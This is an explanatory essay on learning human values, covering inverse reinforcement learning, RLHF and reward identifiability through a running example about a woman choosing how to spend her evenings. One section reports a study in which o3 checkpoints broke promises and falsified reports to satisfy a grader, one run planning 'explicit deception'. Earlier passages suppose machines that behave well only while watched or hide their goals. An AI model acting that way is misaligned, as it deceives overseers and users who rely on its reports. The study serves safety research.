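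Another possibility is that many people behave decently because others reward and punish them. A machine could likewise learn to behave in ways people reward, then stop once they can no longer hold it to account. Programmers couldn't prevent this by making every value permanent, because some should change with circumstances. When aircraft arrived, for example, people had to rethink what it meant to own land. A machine's needs may also affect its values. A reader of Goertzel's post pointed out that a machine doesn't eat, so it might come to value cows' lives as much as human lives far sooner than people would. It might change its mind about energy policy more slowly than people, since it runs on electricity.

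None of this refutes Goertzel, and the story about empathy is one person's account of themselves. But the story suggests that someone can pass everyday social tests for years while badly misunderstanding what other people feel. Tests of behaviour are weaker evidence about a machine's values than about its competence.

### What language models changed

In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that OpenAI's language model GPT-4, released that year, should have made Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger more optimistic. His claim was about specifying human values, a step between understanding them and pursuing them. He did not accuse the three of having thought that a superintelligence would fail to understand people. For Barnett, specifying values means having a function that people can consult and that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. A machine that merely understood human values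 wouldn't provide one, because it could lie or stay silent. He thought GPT-4 came close, since anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and usually get a sensible answer.

Barnett quoted older MIRI writing that seemed to treat this step as hard, including a remark by Soares that safely extracting preferences from a model of a person "would be no easy task". He accepted that getting a machine to pursue the resulting function was a separate problem and didn't claim that anyone had solved it.

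Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a superintelligence to be good at predicting what people would approve of. He said that getting something into a machine's predictions is different from getting it into its preferences, and that the complexity of human values matters because it makes the second job harder. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be useful but don't solve the main problem. Someone else in the discussion pointed out that a short program could dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered what is good, and nobody would think it had solved much of the problem.

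Soares thought Barnett was looking at the wrong kind of question. GPT-4 can answer questions such as what to do if Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. Soares thought the hard part was picking out concepts that remain good when a very powerful machine optimises for them, and he didn't think people's answers to ethical dilemmas contain that information. When Barnett asked whether ordinary humans could do any better, Soares said they couldn't do it directly, but sufficiently careful people might manage it indirectly, by pointing the machine at what they would conclude after reflection. He expected worse results from pointing it at a language model's prediction of what people would conclude, because small flaws in the model could compound.

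Bensinger explained why beliefs might be easier to get right than preferences. Reality "bites back" when a machine has false beliefs. A defect in reasoning that spoils its economics will probably spoil its astrophysics too, so training tends to remove the defect. But a machine that cares nothing for human welfare can be excellent at both. Another participant objected that training discourages whatever the developers penalise, so if half of the training examples reward good conduct, bad preferences should be penalised as much as bad physics. Bensinger answered with the example of a machine that its developers are training to want as many diamonds as possible. The machine actually wants to calculate digits of pi, but believes that producing diamonds is the best way to do that. It would behave just as its developers hoped, so training would not correct its preferences.

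Barnett seems right about the part of the problem he singled out. A programmer who wanted to rank Ana's options once had to find a weight above 97 for company. Today the programmer could describe the three options to a language model, which would put the drip last. This is a much better starting point than defining happiness in terms of arithmetic and memory addresses. But the model has learned mostly from cases that people have thought to write about. A machine searching for the highest-rated of all possible options would look well beyond those cases, and if the model overrated some strange option, the search would tend to find it. Good answers about drips and flat tyres are weak evidence that the model would rate strange options correctly, and they don't show whether a machine would act on the answers.

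### A test of understanding and motive

Researchers can now test how far a model's behaviour follows what it believes its developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Their longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives the full details.

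When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores its answers. A model whose goal is to do what its developers intend behaves the same as one whose goal is a high score whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues distinguished these goals by changing the model's beliefs about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, in which the grader rewards one thing and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. The documents described only the preferences and not how any AI behaved, so the models had no examples of behaviour to imitate.

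The measure was the difference between the two copies:

gap = rate of X when the grader wants X and leadership wants Y − rate of X when the grader wants Y and leadership wants X

A positive gap means that the model favors the grader's preferences. Without an opposing party, the result would be ambiguous, since a model that learned only that the grader likes X might infer that users like X too and produce X to please them. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model may suspect a test and do what it thinks the testers want to see.

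The first experiments used matters of style in computer code, such as single or double quotation marks, where neither choice is better. They tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions had a stronger tendency to side with the grader against users, leadership or an invented EU law. In conflicts between two of those other parties, the models' preference for one over the other changed comparatively little.

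The researchers then tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't finish the job without it. The table shows the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
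| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late version could keep its promise, and usually did when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator. In one run the researchers chose as an illustration, the late version recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that the grader would run tests on the code and that an honest admission would fail them. It then called its plan "explicit deception" and carried it out.

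To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to three models that they had trained to please a particular party. It mostly identified the right party, although the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. They also tried it on two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that taught them to cheat on coding tests. On a question of coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points for one model, up from 33 without that training, and only 15 for the other, up from 2.

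The evidence that the tendency grows during training comes from a single run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. Training on the invented documents may have changed the models in ways that nobody checked. Since the o3 versions had no safety training, the results may not apply to models the public uses. The results also don't test Goertzel's thesis, because nobody was trying to teach these versions human values.

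Still, the late version of o3 is a neural network, much closer to Loosemore's preferred design than to his logical machine. It could state what its developers wanted and then act against it, with no sign that the conflict disrupted its reasoning. Bensinger described this combination, and Loosemore thought no intelligent system could sustain it. But o3's behavior was on a far smaller scale than the nanny's, and the model wasn't facing a world full of people begging it to stop.

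### How exact the motives have to be

If training can leave a machine with motives that differ from the intended ones, it matters how large a difference people could tolerate. Joe Carlsmith takes up this question in *How Human-like Do Safe AI Motivations Need to Be?*, replying to Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect current methods to produce machines with a complicated mix of strange drives. He compares motives to vision. Image-recognition models classify pictures somewhat differently from people, and some altered pictures that would fool no person fool them. They can still be reliable enough for practical use, even on pictures unlike those they trained on. A machine with somewhat alien motives might be similarly reliable.

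Carlsmith is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that this could work, but he shares their alarm at having to try it. It seems "extremely dangerous" to him to trust that machines with strange drives and greater intelligence than people will turn down chances to take control. If developers must rely on this with early systems, he wants them to move quickly to another arrangement.

The comparison with vision is helpful partly because the two cases differ. An image-recognition model that sorts holiday photographs doesn't search for pictures it would misclassify, so its odd mistakes rarely come up. A machine that searches for whatever best satisfies its own motives is much more likely to find cases where those motives differ from people's.

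## How inverse reinforcement learning works

An IRL problem starts with a Markov decision process that has no reward function. The learner usually knows the rest of the model, including the discount factor γ. It also has demonstrations, which are records of the states someone was in and the actions they took in them. The task is to find a reward function that explains those actions. Researchers usually call the demonstrator the expert, even if that person is an ordinary driver or, like Ana, is deciding how to spend an evening.

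The main algorithms differ in what counts as an explanation of the expert's behaviour. The earliest ones look for a reward function under which that behaviour is the best possible. Later ones allow for mistakes by the expert and look for one that makes the behaviour likely.

### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell begin with the case where the learner knows the expert's whole policy. Call the expert's action in each state a₁. Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities when the expert acts, Pₐ the matrix for some other action a, and R the list of rewards, one per state. From each state, the expert can expect a total discounted reward of

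V = R + γP₁R + γ²P₁²R + … = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R

where I is the identity matrix. The expert's policy is optimal if, in every state and for every other action a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The expert's action leads on average to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. Oh derives this in the university lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* from the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state equal to its own reward plus the discounted value of what comes next.

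A reward of zero in every state satisfies the condition, because then no action is better than any other. Ng and Russell therefore need a rule for choosing among the reward functions that pass. Theirs picks the one that makes the expert's action beat the best alternative by the largest margin, added up over all states:

maximise Σ_s [Q(s, a₁) − max_{a ≠ a₁} Q(s, a)] − λ Σ_s |R(s)|

Here Q(s, a) is the total expected reward from taking action a in state s and then following the expert's policy. A computer can solve this by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. Multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies the margin by ten, so the rewards need an upper limit (Brown University lecture slides, 2024). The λ term favours simple reward functions. In one of Ng and Russell's examples, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* reproduces, only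 one state has any reward. If λ is too high, the penalty outweighs the margin and every reward drops to zero.

The margin rule is a convention that the expert's behaviour doesn't particularly support. Someone who slightly prefers the bus to cycling and someone who is terrified of cycling may both take the bus every day, and the rule would give the same large difference for both. The assumption of optimal behaviour also fits Ana badly. If all ten of her choices were optimal, calling a friend and watching television would have to be equally good, and it would mean nothing that she called four times as often.

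### Doing as well as the expert

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) aimed instead for a machine that performs as well as the expert, whether or not it finds the expert's real reward function. Their main example was motorway driving, in which people trade off a safe following distance, a reasonable speed, a preference for certain lanes and many other factors. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they didn't think they could say how much weight each factor should get. In a footnote, they suggest that the true reward for driving is perhaps "personal happiness", which is hard to express as a function of what is on the road.

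They describe each state by a list of features φ(s), such as whether the car has just hit another one, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of these features, w·φ(s). A policy's feature expectations are the discounted totals of each feature that it produces on average:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

The policy's expected total reward is then w·μ(π). If a machine's feature expectations are within a small distance ε of the expert's, its expected total reward is within ε of the expert's for any weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The machine can therefore closely match the expert's performance without knowing which weights are correct.

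The algorithm begins with a random policy. In each round, it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, and adds that policy to its list. It stops when no weights give the expert a margin above ε, at which point some mixture of the policies on the list matches the expert closely enough. Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds and the number of demonstrations that suffice both grow only a little faster than the number of features.

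Abbeel and Ng tested the method in a driving simulator, where one of them demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. The learner imitated all five, including a "nasty" style that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. Two of the other styles hit cars equally often. In one, the driver stayed off the road but swerved back to hit cars in the right lane. In the other, the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored other cars. For the first style, collisions had the largest of the six listed weights, at 0.108. For the second, collisions had a weight of 0.009, compared with 0.813 for being in the middle lane. The inferred weights therefore distinguished a driver who wanted to crash from one who didn't care. But Abbeel and Ng stress that their theory guarantees the learner's performance, not the accuracy of the weights, and they chose the final policies by inspection.

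### Allowing for mistakes

The usual way to allow for mistakes is to assume noisily rational choice, in which people choose better options more often but not always. The probability of choosing option *a* is

P(a) = exp(βR(a)) / Σ_b exp(βR(b))

where the sum covers all the available options. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is 0, every option is equally likely, and if β is very large, the person almost always picks the best one.

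Suppose β is 1 for Ana. The bottom of the fraction is the same for both of her options, so it cancels when the machine divides one probability by the other:

P(call) / P(television) = exp(R(call) − R(television))

She called a friend on eight evenings and watched television on two, so the ratio is 4. Therefore

R(call) − R(television) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

With β at 2, the same evenings would give half this difference. Ten evenings are also not much evidence. Someone who calls on 60% of evenings in the long run would have a difference of only 0.41, but would still call on eight or more evenings out of ten about one time in six.

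In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the same kind of choice rule to give each possible reward function a probability, instead of picking just one. The learner starts with a prior probability P(R) for each reward function and updates it on the demonstrations:

P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(R) × exp(β Σᵢ Q*(sᵢ, aᵢ)) / Z(R)

Q*(s, a) is the total reward the expert can expect under R by taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally afterwards. For Ana's single-step evenings, it is just the reward of the option. Z(R) makes the probabilities of the expert's possible choices add up to 1. Suppose the machine initially assigns equal probability to two hypotheses, that Ana is indifferent between her options and that she values the call 1.39 more. After the ten evenings, the second hypothesis has a probability of about 87%.

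The prior can include other knowledge, such as that most states in a planning problem have little or no reward, or that neighbouring situations in a dungeon game tend to have related rewards. Ramachandran and Amir show that Ng and Russell's method is a special case of theirs, with a fully known optimal policy and a prior that favours rewards near zero. They also compared the two methods on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, using one simulated expert that had not finished learning and another that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method estimated both experts' rewards more accurately. This is encouraging because neither expert made mistakes in exactly the way the formula assumes, though both were far simpler than a person.

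Ramachandran and Amir also prove that a machine that has to settle on one policy does best, on average, by taking the mean of the possible reward functions, weighted by these probabilities, and acting optimally for that mean. Such a machine can therefore be unsure what Ana wants and still behave exactly as if it were certain that the mean was right.

### Maximum entropy and taxi drivers

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply noisy choice to whole routes instead of single actions. They start from Abbeel and Ng's idea of matching the expert's features, but many different patterns of behaviour can produce the same feature totals. They choose the pattern with the greatest entropy, which means the one that spreads probability as evenly as it can while still matching the totals. If *f* is the list of feature totals along a route, and θ the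 list of weights, the result for a road network is

P(route) = exp(θ·f) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Equally good routes are equally likely, and better routes are exponentially more likely.

The maximum entropy model can differ from a model that applies noisy choice at each junction. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and the first junction offers a choice between route 3 and a road that later splits into routes 1 and 2. The junction-by-junction model gives route 3 a probability of 50% and the others 25% each, while the maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third.

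To find the weights, the learner makes the observed routes as probable as possible. The slope of their average log-probability tells it which way to adjust the weights, and this slope has a simple form:

slope = observed feature totals − feature totals the model expects

If drivers use more motorways than the model predicts, the algorithm raises the weight on motorways. It stops adjusting the weights when the predicted and observed totals match. Calculating the predicted totals by listing every possible route would take far too long, so the algorithm first works backwards from the destination to find the probability of each turn. It then works forwards from the start to find how often a driver would use each road.

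Ana's observed averages are 2.6 units of pleasure and 0.8 units of company per evening. If both weights start at zero, the model predicts that she will choose each option half the time, which gives averages of 2 and 0.5. Subtracting these from the observed averages gives a slope of 0.6 for pleasure and 0.3 for company. Adding the full slope to the weights raises the predicted share of calls to about 82%, which is slightly too high, so the next step lowers the weights slightly. They settle at about 0.55 for pleasure and 0.28 for company, and the difference in reward between the call and television is again 1.39.

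Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on 12 weeks of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles. Their road network had more than 300,000 segments, and 22 features described the types of road and turn on each route. After fitting the models to a fifth of the usable trips, they predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from each trip's start and end points.

| Model | Average share of the route's distance predicted | Trips with at least 90% predicted |
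|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Noisy choice at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The improvement over simply predicting the fastest route is real but moderate, probably because speed is most of what a taxi driver wants.

### The same model in economics

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that economists have worked on much the same problem for decades. They use dynamic discrete choice models to infer people's preferences from a series of choices. In these models, people always choose the option that is best for them at the time. Their choices look random because each option's value includes a changing private component that the economist can't see.

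Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that if these private components follow a Gumbel distribution, a kind of skewed bell curve, the economists' model predicts exactly the same behaviour as maximum entropy IRL. Ana's two evenings of television could therefore have been lapses, or she could have had a headache that was not recorded in the machine's data. More data of the same kind would not help distinguish these explanations. The distinction still matters, because a machine built to help her should probably correct a lapse but accept a choice she made because of a headache.

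IRL researchers mostly use the model to train machines from demonstrations, while economists mostly use it to predict what people would do under different conditions. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the highest taxes on new cars in the world. Since the tax had rarely changed much, past data could not directly show what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car buyers' preferences from their choices under the high tax, then simulated how buyers would behave under other rates. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

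### Copying a task and serving a person

A machine can use IRL to copy how a person does a task, or to learn what a person values so that it can serve them. Abbeel and Ng's method is designed for copying. A machine that copied Ana would call a friend on 80% of evenings and do as well as she does, whatever her real weights are. If the pleasure drip became available, the machine would not use it, because even occasional use would push average pleasure above her 2.6 units.

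Such a machine would be safe in that respect but not much use to Ana, who can already make her own phone calls. A machine that serves her should help her get what she values, without seeking company for itself. It may find out which friends are free or suggest things she has never tried. To do this, it needs a reward function that is accurate for options she has never faced.

A reward function usually carries over to new situations better than a policy does but, as Arora and Doshi note, the learner may have to extend it to new states. Extending it can be the hard part. The weights of 0.55 and 0.28 reproduce Ana's ten evenings perfectly, and they give the call a reward of about 1.9 and the drip about 55. A machine that served her by maximising this function would connect the drip. Other weights fit the same evenings equally well, and some of them rank the call first.

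So the same data and the same fitted weights can be good enough for copying and disastrous for serving.

### Route choice in Google Maps

The largest published use of IRL is in Google Maps. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) models the world's roads as an MDP with 200 million states, mostly single road segments, in which the actions are turns. A policy would need an action for every combination of segment and destination. A reward function is much more compact, because the system can compute the reward for each turn in advance and then use a fast search to find the best route for any trip.

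The researchers trained the system on 110 million routes and compared it with a reward function that engineers had tuned by hand, which used predicted travel time plus penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the driver's route exactly. For driving worldwide, the hand-tuned version was right 42.8% of the time and the learned version 49.6%, a relative improvement of 15.9%. For mopeds and scooters, which they could test only in some regions, the relative improvement was 24.1%.

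The choice between the better IRL algorithms made little difference to accuracy. In nine test cities, the new algorithm beat its nearest rival by only about 0.4% on driving routes. It assumes that drivers weigh all possible routes for the next few turns and then expect to take the best route from there. Looking ten steps ahead worked best, and training was 70% faster than with the maximum entropy method. The form of the reward function mattered more. A weighted sum of road features was right 45.5% of the time in the test cities. Adding a neural network and a separate adjustable number for every road segment raised this to 50.3%.

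Some of those extra numbers do not represent preferences. On one route in Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the system learned a large positive reward for the segment with the gate. This reward corrected an error in the map, which is useful for giving directions, but it would mislead a machine designed to learn what drivers value, since they presumably did not value the gate itself.

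Reward functions learned in one region predicted routes less well in others. Barnes and colleagues attribute this to local preferences, but the reward functions could also have been correcting for local map errors, which wouldn't help elsewhere. The drivers were using navigation when Google recorded their trips, so the suggested routes may have influenced the choices used to learn the reward functions.

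*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) reviews later work on routes and daily schedules. It finds the strongest evidence for tasks such as planning on large networks and filling in incomplete journeys, and limited evidence about transfer between networks or what happens when someone changes the conditions. A reward function that reproduces today's routes may not predict what drivers will do after a new toll or a road closure, partly because drivers respond to the congestion that others cause. The drip would change Ana's options much more than a toll changes a driver's.

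### Language models

A language model also fits the framework. The state is the text so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of one), and the demonstrations are examples of good answers. Ordinary training on demonstrations copies the policy directly by raising the probability of each token given the text before it. With this training, errors can build up over a long answer because the model has to continue from its own mistakes.

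In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Wulfmeier and colleagues tried an IRL method that adds a term to ordinary training, linking the value of each token to the value of what follows. The main benefit was more varied answers from models that still performed well on their tasks. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal also got better results with an inferred reward than with demonstrations alone.

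Researchers can also apply IRL to a finished model to find out what its training rewarded. In 2024, Joselowitz and colleagues did this with models that had learned to avoid toxic language. The best reward function they recovered agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. The method could help audit a model whose training is secret, but toxicity is only one narrow aspect of a model's behavior. A function that usually separates toxic text from harmless text might still differ from the original reward in cases the test didn't include.

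### Learning from comparisons

Developers more often learn rewards from people's choices of the better of two answers, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a reward model *r* to these choices, usually with the formula

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is noisily rational choice between two options, with β set to 1. If judges prefer answer A in eight of ten comparisons, the estimated difference in reward is ln 4, as it was for Ana. In a 2025 review, Sun and van der Schaar discuss RLHF and other ways of aligning language models as forms of IRL, since they all infer a missing reward from human data.

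Standard IRL, however, learns from people's behavior, while RLHF learns from their judgments about options that someone else has chosen to show them. People can therefore use RLHF to teach things they can't demonstrate. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues used about 900 comparisons of short video clips to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. RLHF also simplifies the calculation, because most IRL methods have to solve a planning problem each time they adjust the reward, and learning from a comparison between two complete answers doesn't require this.

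The most important difference for Ana is that someone could ask her about the drip. If she said she would rather call a friend, the machine would have evidence it could not get from watching any number of her ordinary evenings. Her answer would depend on how well the question described the drip, and she would be judging something she had never experienced. Somebody would also have to think of asking, which is easy for the drip but not for an option nobody has imagined.

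After fitting the reward model, developers train the language model to score highly on it, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the standard version, the ideal result gives each answer a probability proportional to

original probability × exp(r / η)

where η is the strength of the penalty. If Ana's machine started from her own habits, the drip would have an original probability of zero, and no reward could raise it. The same rule would stop the machine from ever suggesting anything new. Language models give almost every possible answer some small probability, so for them the penalty discourages unusual answers without forbidding them. If the drip started with one chance in a million, a reward of 55 and an η of 1 would multiply that chance by exp(55), or about 8 × 10²³, before the probabilities were rescaled to add up to 1. The machine would then choose the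 drip almost every time.

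## Why the same behaviour fits many different values

Infinitely many pairs of weights reproduce Ana's ten evenings, including the 0.55 and 0.28 that made the drip so attractive. Watching her for ten years would show more exactly how often she calls a friend, but not which pair is right. Statisticians would say that her reward function is not identifiable from her evenings at home, meaning that no amount of data of that kind could single it out.

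This would be true even if the machine had a perfect model of how she makes decisions. Suppose it correctly models her as noisily rational with β equal to 1, and has enough observations to establish that she calls on 80% of evenings. Real machines also have to estimate how people choose, which makes the problem worse.

### Zeros, constants and scale

Some changes to a reward function don't affect what a person does. The table shows a reward of 1.39 for calling a friend and 0 for watching television, then three ways of changing both numbers.

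| Change | Call | Television | Ana always picks the best option | Ana is noisily rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 0 | Calls every evening | Calls on 80% of evenings |
| Add 5 to both | 6.39 | 5 | Calls every evening | Calls on 80% |
| Double both | 2.77 | 0 | Calls every evening | Calls on 94% |
| Set both to zero | 0 | 0 | Could do anything | Calls on 50% |

Adding a constant never changes either column. This is harmless because the constant doesn't affect which option is better. It would do so only if some choices led to more evenings than others.

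The all-zero reward is a more serious problem if people always choose optimally. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that no single experiment can rule it out. Someone who cares about nothing may happen to behave exactly like a person with strong preferences.

Ana's noisy choices rule out both the all-zero reward and the doubled one, because her mistakes are informative. As *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes, a person who never made mistakes would reveal only which option was best. But the machine can recover the reward's scale only because it knows β.

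### Enjoying the calls or wanting the friends

A less obvious change becomes possible when today's choice affects tomorrow's situation. Suppose that if Ana calls a friend tonight, she begins tomorrow evening in touch with her friends, and if she watches television, she begins it out of touch. Her discount factor is 0.9. Here are two reward functions she might have:

- 1.39 for every call, and nothing for anything else
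- 1.54 for every evening she begins in touch, whatever she then does, and nothing for anything else

If Ana wants only to be in touch, a call gives her no reward tonight but makes tomorrow worth 1.54 more, which is worth 0.9 × 1.54 = 1.39 tonight. So calling is worth 1.39 more to her than television in both cases, and she calls on 80% of evenings. She might love talking on the phone, or she might only put up with it to keep her friends.

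Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, describe the general form of this change, known as potential-based shaping. It gives each state *s* a number Φ(s), called its potential, and replaces the reward for moving from *s* to *s′* with

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A potential of 1.54 for being in touch and 0 for being out of touch turns the reward for being in touch into the reward for calling. The change doesn't affect behaviour because the extra terms cancel. Each state's potential enters once when Ana arrives and again, with the opposite sign and the same discount, when she leaves. Over an endless series of evenings, the extra terms add up to minus the potential of her starting state, which is the same whatever she does. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also proves the converse. If a change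 to the rewards shifts the total of every possible path from a starting state by the same amount, it must be shaping, apart from arbitrary changes to transitions unreachable from that state.

Ng and colleagues were studying reward shaping, in which designers give a reinforcement learner extra rewards to help it find a good policy sooner. These rewards can backfire. A robot that gets a bonus for each step towards its target, and no penalty for stepping away, can collect bonuses forever by going in circles. Bonuses based on a potential avoid this, because the robot loses as it moves away what it gained as it approached. This kind of shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, which is useful to the designer but also means that someone who sees only the policy cannot detect the shaping.

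### What one environment can reveal

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly how much remains unknown when a machine observes a noisily rational person in a single environment. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and any function *v* that gives each state a number. They prove that exactly one reward function produces that policy and makes *v* the long-run value of each state:

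f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

Here λ is 1/β, and T gives the probability of reaching each next state. The machine can observe π and T, but any choice of *v* gives a reward function that fits the observed behaviour.

Counting the unknowns leads to the same result. With *n* states and *k* actions, there are *n* × *k* unknown rewards. The policy provides only *n* × (*k* − 1) independent probabilities, because those in each state must add up to 1, so *n* numbers remain free. Ana has two states, in touch and out of touch, which gives four rewards and two observed probabilities. One of the two free numbers is the harmless constant, and the other is how much she values being in touch for its own sake. According to Kang, the economists Magnac and Thesmar had proved essentially the same result in 2002, in the language of discrete choice.

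*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to rewards that depend on how an action turns out. Behaviour then reveals only the average reward over the possible outcomes. If Ana's friends answer half the time, an average of 1.39 could mean 2.78 for an answered call and 0 for an unanswered one, or 1.39 for dialling, whether or not anyone answers.

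Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the machine uses the reward function in the environment where it learned it. Skalse and colleagues show that shaping and redistributing reward between outcomes leave the best policy in that environment unchanged. The ambiguity matters when the environment changes. Suppose Ana's friends begin dropping in, so that she is always in touch. If she enjoys the calls, she will keep calling on 80% of evenings, but if she only wanted to be in touch, calling no longer gains her anything and she will call on 50%. Cao and colleagues connect this to the Lucas critique in economics, the argument that people's decision rules change when government policy does, so a model of their old behaviour predicts their new behaviour poorly.

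Skalse and colleagues also prove a stronger result for rewards that can depend on an action's outcome. If the chances of an action's outcomes differ between the old environment and a new one, reward functions that fit the old behaviour perfectly can give that action any expected reward in the new one. So if Ana's friends started answering every call, the old data would put no limit on what a call was worth to her. The ambiguity is smaller if the designers rule out rewards that depend on outcomes, but they need a reason for doing so.

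### How the nanny can return

Cao and colleagues note that behaviour gives no information about states a person cannot reach, so Ana's behaviour alone puts no limit on the drip's reward. Designers hope to solve this problem by describing options in terms of shared features. If Ana's reward is a weighted sum of pleasure and company, her ordinary evenings provide evidence about the reward of any option the machine can describe in those terms.

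They don't say enough, however. A call gives her two more units of pleasure than television and one more unit of company, so her behaviour requires only that

2 × (weight on pleasure) + (weight on company) = 1.39

This is one equation with two unknowns. The table gives three of its solutions.

| Weight on pleasure | Weight on company | Reward for call | Reward for television | Reward for drip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
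| 0.693 | 0 | 2.08 | 0.69 | 69.3 |
| 0 | 1.386 | 1.39 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 1.586 | 1.29 | −0.1 | −10 |

In every row the call scores 1.39 higher than television, so all three pairs of weights give the ten evenings the same probability. The rows describe a person who cares only about pleasure, one who cares only about company, and one who wants company and slightly dislikes pleasure. A machine that maximised the top row would connect the drip, while one that maximised either of the others would dial a friend's number. The top row is the nanny's goal, and the machine learned it from Ana without misjudging how she chooses.

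On the line of solutions, the drip wins wherever the weight on pleasure is above about 0.014. Ana's evenings don't show which side of that number her own weight is on. The fitted weight on pleasure, 0.55, was well above it because the algorithm started with both weights at zero. The call beats television by twice as much on pleasure as on company, so every step moved the weight on pleasure twice as far as the weight on company, which ended at 0.28. From another starting point, the algorithm would have stopped elsewhere on the line, perhaps where the call wins, so whether the machine drugged Ana would depend on the starting weights a programmer happened to choose.

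The illustration makes some strong assumptions. It treats reward as a linear function of pleasure, from the 1 to 3 units of an ordinary evening up to 100. If enjoyment levelled off, the drip might be worth little more than a phone call, even to someone who cared only about pleasure. The illustration also assumes that 100 and 0 describe the drip correctly, and ignores that a permanent drip would replace every later evening. A sensible prior could make some of the weights unlikely, such as those that represent a dislike of pleasure, but it would come from the designers or from data about other people, since it can't be learned from Ana's evenings.

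Adding more realistic features would not necessarily help. Ana presumably values being able to change her mind tomorrow, which a permanent drip would prevent. A machine could include this as a third feature, but calling and watching television both leave her free to change her mind, so her choices between them would be the same whether she cared about that freedom a great deal or not at all.

### Watching in more than one environment

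Adding an option can help the machine distinguish between values that fit the same behaviour, even when observing more evenings wouldn't. Suppose Ana could also take a long bath, which gives 3 units of pleasure and no company. If she cared only about pleasure, she would take a bath on 44% of evenings and call a friend on another 44%. With a weight of zero on pleasure, she would take a bath on 17% of evenings, and with a weight of −0.1, on 14%. A few weeks of observation would probably show whether she cares only about pleasure. Distinguishing zero from −0.1 would take much longer, but the machine wouldn't need to, because she would prefer the call to the drip with either weight. Adding the bath wouldn't show how much she values the freedom to change her mind, because she can always get out.

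The ambiguity from shaping can similarly be resolved by changing what actions lead to. Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour under the same reward function in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, is usually enough to determine the reward function up to a constant. For example, Ana's behaviour on the evenings when her friends drop in shows whether she enjoys the calls themselves.

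This result is encouraging, but its conditions are demanding. The reward must be the same in both environments. If Ana's values changed when her friends started visiting, or if the machine compared her with a neighbour who wants different things, there may be no reward function that fits both records. The machine must also know the discount factors and the effects of every action. If the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

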